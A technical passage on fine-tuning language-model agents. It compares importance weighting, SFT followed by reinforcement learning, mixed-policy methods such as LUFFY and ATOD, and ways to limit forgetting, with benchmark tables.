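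Later variants adjust the rule. *GFT* (2026) multiplies by the probability only below a confidence threshold and uses ordinary SFT above it, so it still weakens the signal on unfamiliar tokens. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) weights whole examples by one minus the student's current chance of solving the task. A task the student already solves 90 percent of the time counts a ninth as much as one it solves 10 percent of the time. This reverses rejection sampling's bias towards easy tasks.

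### Why importance weights fail on long trajectories

Importance weighting tries to make old data stand in for the current student's own. If an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produced a trajectory, its weight is

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The environment's probabilities cancel. On average, this weight corrects for both the states and the steps in the data, provided that the old policy could have produced everything the current one does. However, the weight has high variance.

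Suppose each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, independently of the others. The average weight is then 1 for trajectories of any length, but the average squared weight is $1.04^T$. Dividing the number of trajectories by this average squared weight gives a common estimate of how many equally weighted trajectories would be as informative.

| Number of ratios | Median weight | What 1,000 trajectories are worth |
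|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 456 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.02 | Less than 1 |

With 200 ratios, a few trajectories with huge weights determine the update. Real agent trajectories have thousands of tokens and a ratio for each, though most of those ratios are much closer to 1.

DFT has a version of this problem if it weights each response by the probability of the whole response. That probability is a product of token probabilities, and it is so small that training does almost nothing. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 15.8 percent with this weighting, compared with 15.9 percent for the untrained model and 31.6 percent with a separate weight for each token.

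Most methods therefore use one ratio per token and limit its size. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an importance-weighted version of SFT that compares the current student with a reference model and keeps the weights between 0.2 and 1.8. Such limits stabilize training but introduce bias, because the data keep the old policy's mix of states. If the recordings contain no empty search results, reweighting cannot add them.

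### SFT and reinforcement learning, in sequence or together

The usual way to combine recordings and self-generated runs is to do SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Without SFT, few attempts succeed, so there is little to reinforce. Golubev and colleagues' coding agent went from 20.5 percent after rejection sampling to 39.0 percent after reinforcement learning on its own runs.

Several groups have tried to merge the two stages. LUFFY (2025) adds a teacher's solution to the group of student attempts that GRPO compares. If all the student's attempts fail, the teacher's solution gives GRPO a successful attempt to reinforce. LUFFY also replaces the student's probability $\pi$ for a teacher token with $\pi/(\pi+\lambda)$, which gives unlikely tokens relatively more influence. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.09, while a probability of 0.9 stays at 0.9.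 CHORD (2025) combines an SFT loss with a reinforcement-learning loss, changes the balance between them during training, and weights the loss on each teacher token by how uncertain the student is about it.

Many of these papers reported that mixing beats SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to faulty SFT baselines. One bug, in the training library DeepSpeed, discarded all but the first part of each batch in certain configurations. Another, in OpenRLHF, weighted tokens unevenly. Fixing both raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0 percent. The DeepSpeed bug affected only the baselines, because the mixed methods ran on different software.

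The next table compares the corrected sequence with five mixed methods by average accuracy (%) on mathematics benchmarks, six for Qwen and five for Llama. The LUFFY and ReLIFT scores come from reruns by Limozin and colleagues, and the scores for the other three mixed methods come from those methods' own papers.

| Training | How it combines the two | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
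| SFT only | | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | In sequence | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | Teacher solutions join the student's attempts | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | Alternates, with SFT on unsolved problems | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | Both losses in every batch | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Student continues from part of a teacher's solution | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | SFT if every attempt fails, otherwise GRPO | 52.7 | 21.5 |

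LUFFY still trails the plain sequence when judged by the 50.1 percent its own paper reports for Qwen. With only 50 reinforcement-learning updates, the plain sequence reached 55.6 percent with Qwen and used about half as many operations as LUFFY. On general science and knowledge questions, however, SRFT scored 62.5 percent and the sequence 59.9 percent.

The Llama results show why order matters. After SFT, the model began reinforcement learning already earning about 60 percent of the available reward. The two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran started near zero and never passed 30 percent, because the student had to learn to solve the problems when it was supposed to be refining its solutions.

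This is strong evidence against the published comparisons, but it doesn't rule out mixing. Limozin and colleagues didn't test CHORD or try a mixed stage after a proper SFT stage, and the problems they used don't involve tools. Agents should need a good start at least as much, since they get one reward at the end of many steps, but the size of the advantage may differ.

### Annealing from distillation to reward

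A gradual transition is possible when a teacher can score the student's tokens. Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, have the student act throughout and add two signals for every token it writes:

$$A = \kappa(s)\, w_k \log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta} + \rho(s)\, A^{\text{GRPO}}$$

The first part is the score from on-policy distillation, and the second is the attempt's reward minus the group average. As the update number $s$ increases, the coefficient $\kappa$ falls linearly and $\rho$ rises. The distillation score therefore dominates early in training, when successes are rare. Later, the reward can improve the student beyond its teacher.

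The factor $w_k$ decides how much of the teacher's signal turn $k$ receives. ATOD measures the gap between student and teacher on each turn and the student's own uncertainty, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 within the trajectory, and combines them as

$$w_k = 1 - (1 - \tilde d_k)(1 - \tilde h_k)$$

where $\tilde d_k$ is the gap and $\tilde h_k$ the uncertainty. A turn with a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.84. Late turns often show small gaps only because both models are continuing the same bad history, and the uncertainty term keeps those turns in training.

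The table gives average success rates on ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions, in percent. The teacher was itself trained with GRPO.

| Student | GRPO | On-policy distillation | ATOD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33.2 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.3 | 64.9 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 | 68.9 |

ATOD beat its teacher on average at every size, but scored lower on search questions. The margins are fairly small for this kind of test. All the ALFWorld and WebShop scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each benchmark used 128 test tasks and that each score has a standard error of three or four points.

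Holding both coefficients constant instead of annealing them lowered the average on ALFWorld and WebShop from 83.9 to 74.1 percent. Most of that drop comes from the smallest student on WebShop, whose score fell from 86.7 to 49.2 percent. The other five cases fell by about four points on average.

Tan and colleagues also compared ATOD with a hard switch, in which 80 updates of distillation were followed by 80 of GRPO. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, the hard switch scored lower than ATOD. This is consistent with Limozin and colleagues' finding, because their mixed methods made a weak student learn from a teacher's complete solutions and from rare rewards at the same time, while ATOD's teacher scores whatever the student does. Neither study compared ATOD with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

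### Forgetting

Training on another model's text can also damage skills unrelated to the task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a mechanism, worked out for classification tasks. When several answers mean the same thing but differ in style, they earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't push the model to change how often it uses each one. SFT trains the model to use each one as often as the teacher does, and this shift can interfere with other tasks because they share the same weights.

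If so, a teacher whose style is close to the student's should cause less forgetting. Zhang, Gai and colleagues found this with related and unrelated teachers, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern. SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But only the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, so it also had more to forget. Forgetting isn't inevitable, since the Qwen model scored higher on GPQA after SFT than the models trained with reinforcement learning did.

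Thinking Machines measured forgetting while training Qwen3-8B to be an assistant that knows a company's internal documents. To protect the model's general skills, they also trained some versions on Qwen3-8B's own answers to chat prompts. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
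| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Adding self-written answers prevented most of the damage and worked better than adding answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. But no mixture kept the original score, including the one made up entirely of chat. For the last row, the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher and scored the new model's answers to chat prompts. This restored nearly all of the lost skill and improved the new model's knowledge of the documents, without further training on them.

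The experiment involved no tool calls. Thinking Machines also cites *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and co-authors, 2025) for similar results with on-policy data, but as a general finding about forgetting rather than evidence about agents. A developer could apply the same method to the refund agent by using the version from before the latest SFT to score the current agent's replies, though an old version can restore only the skills it had.
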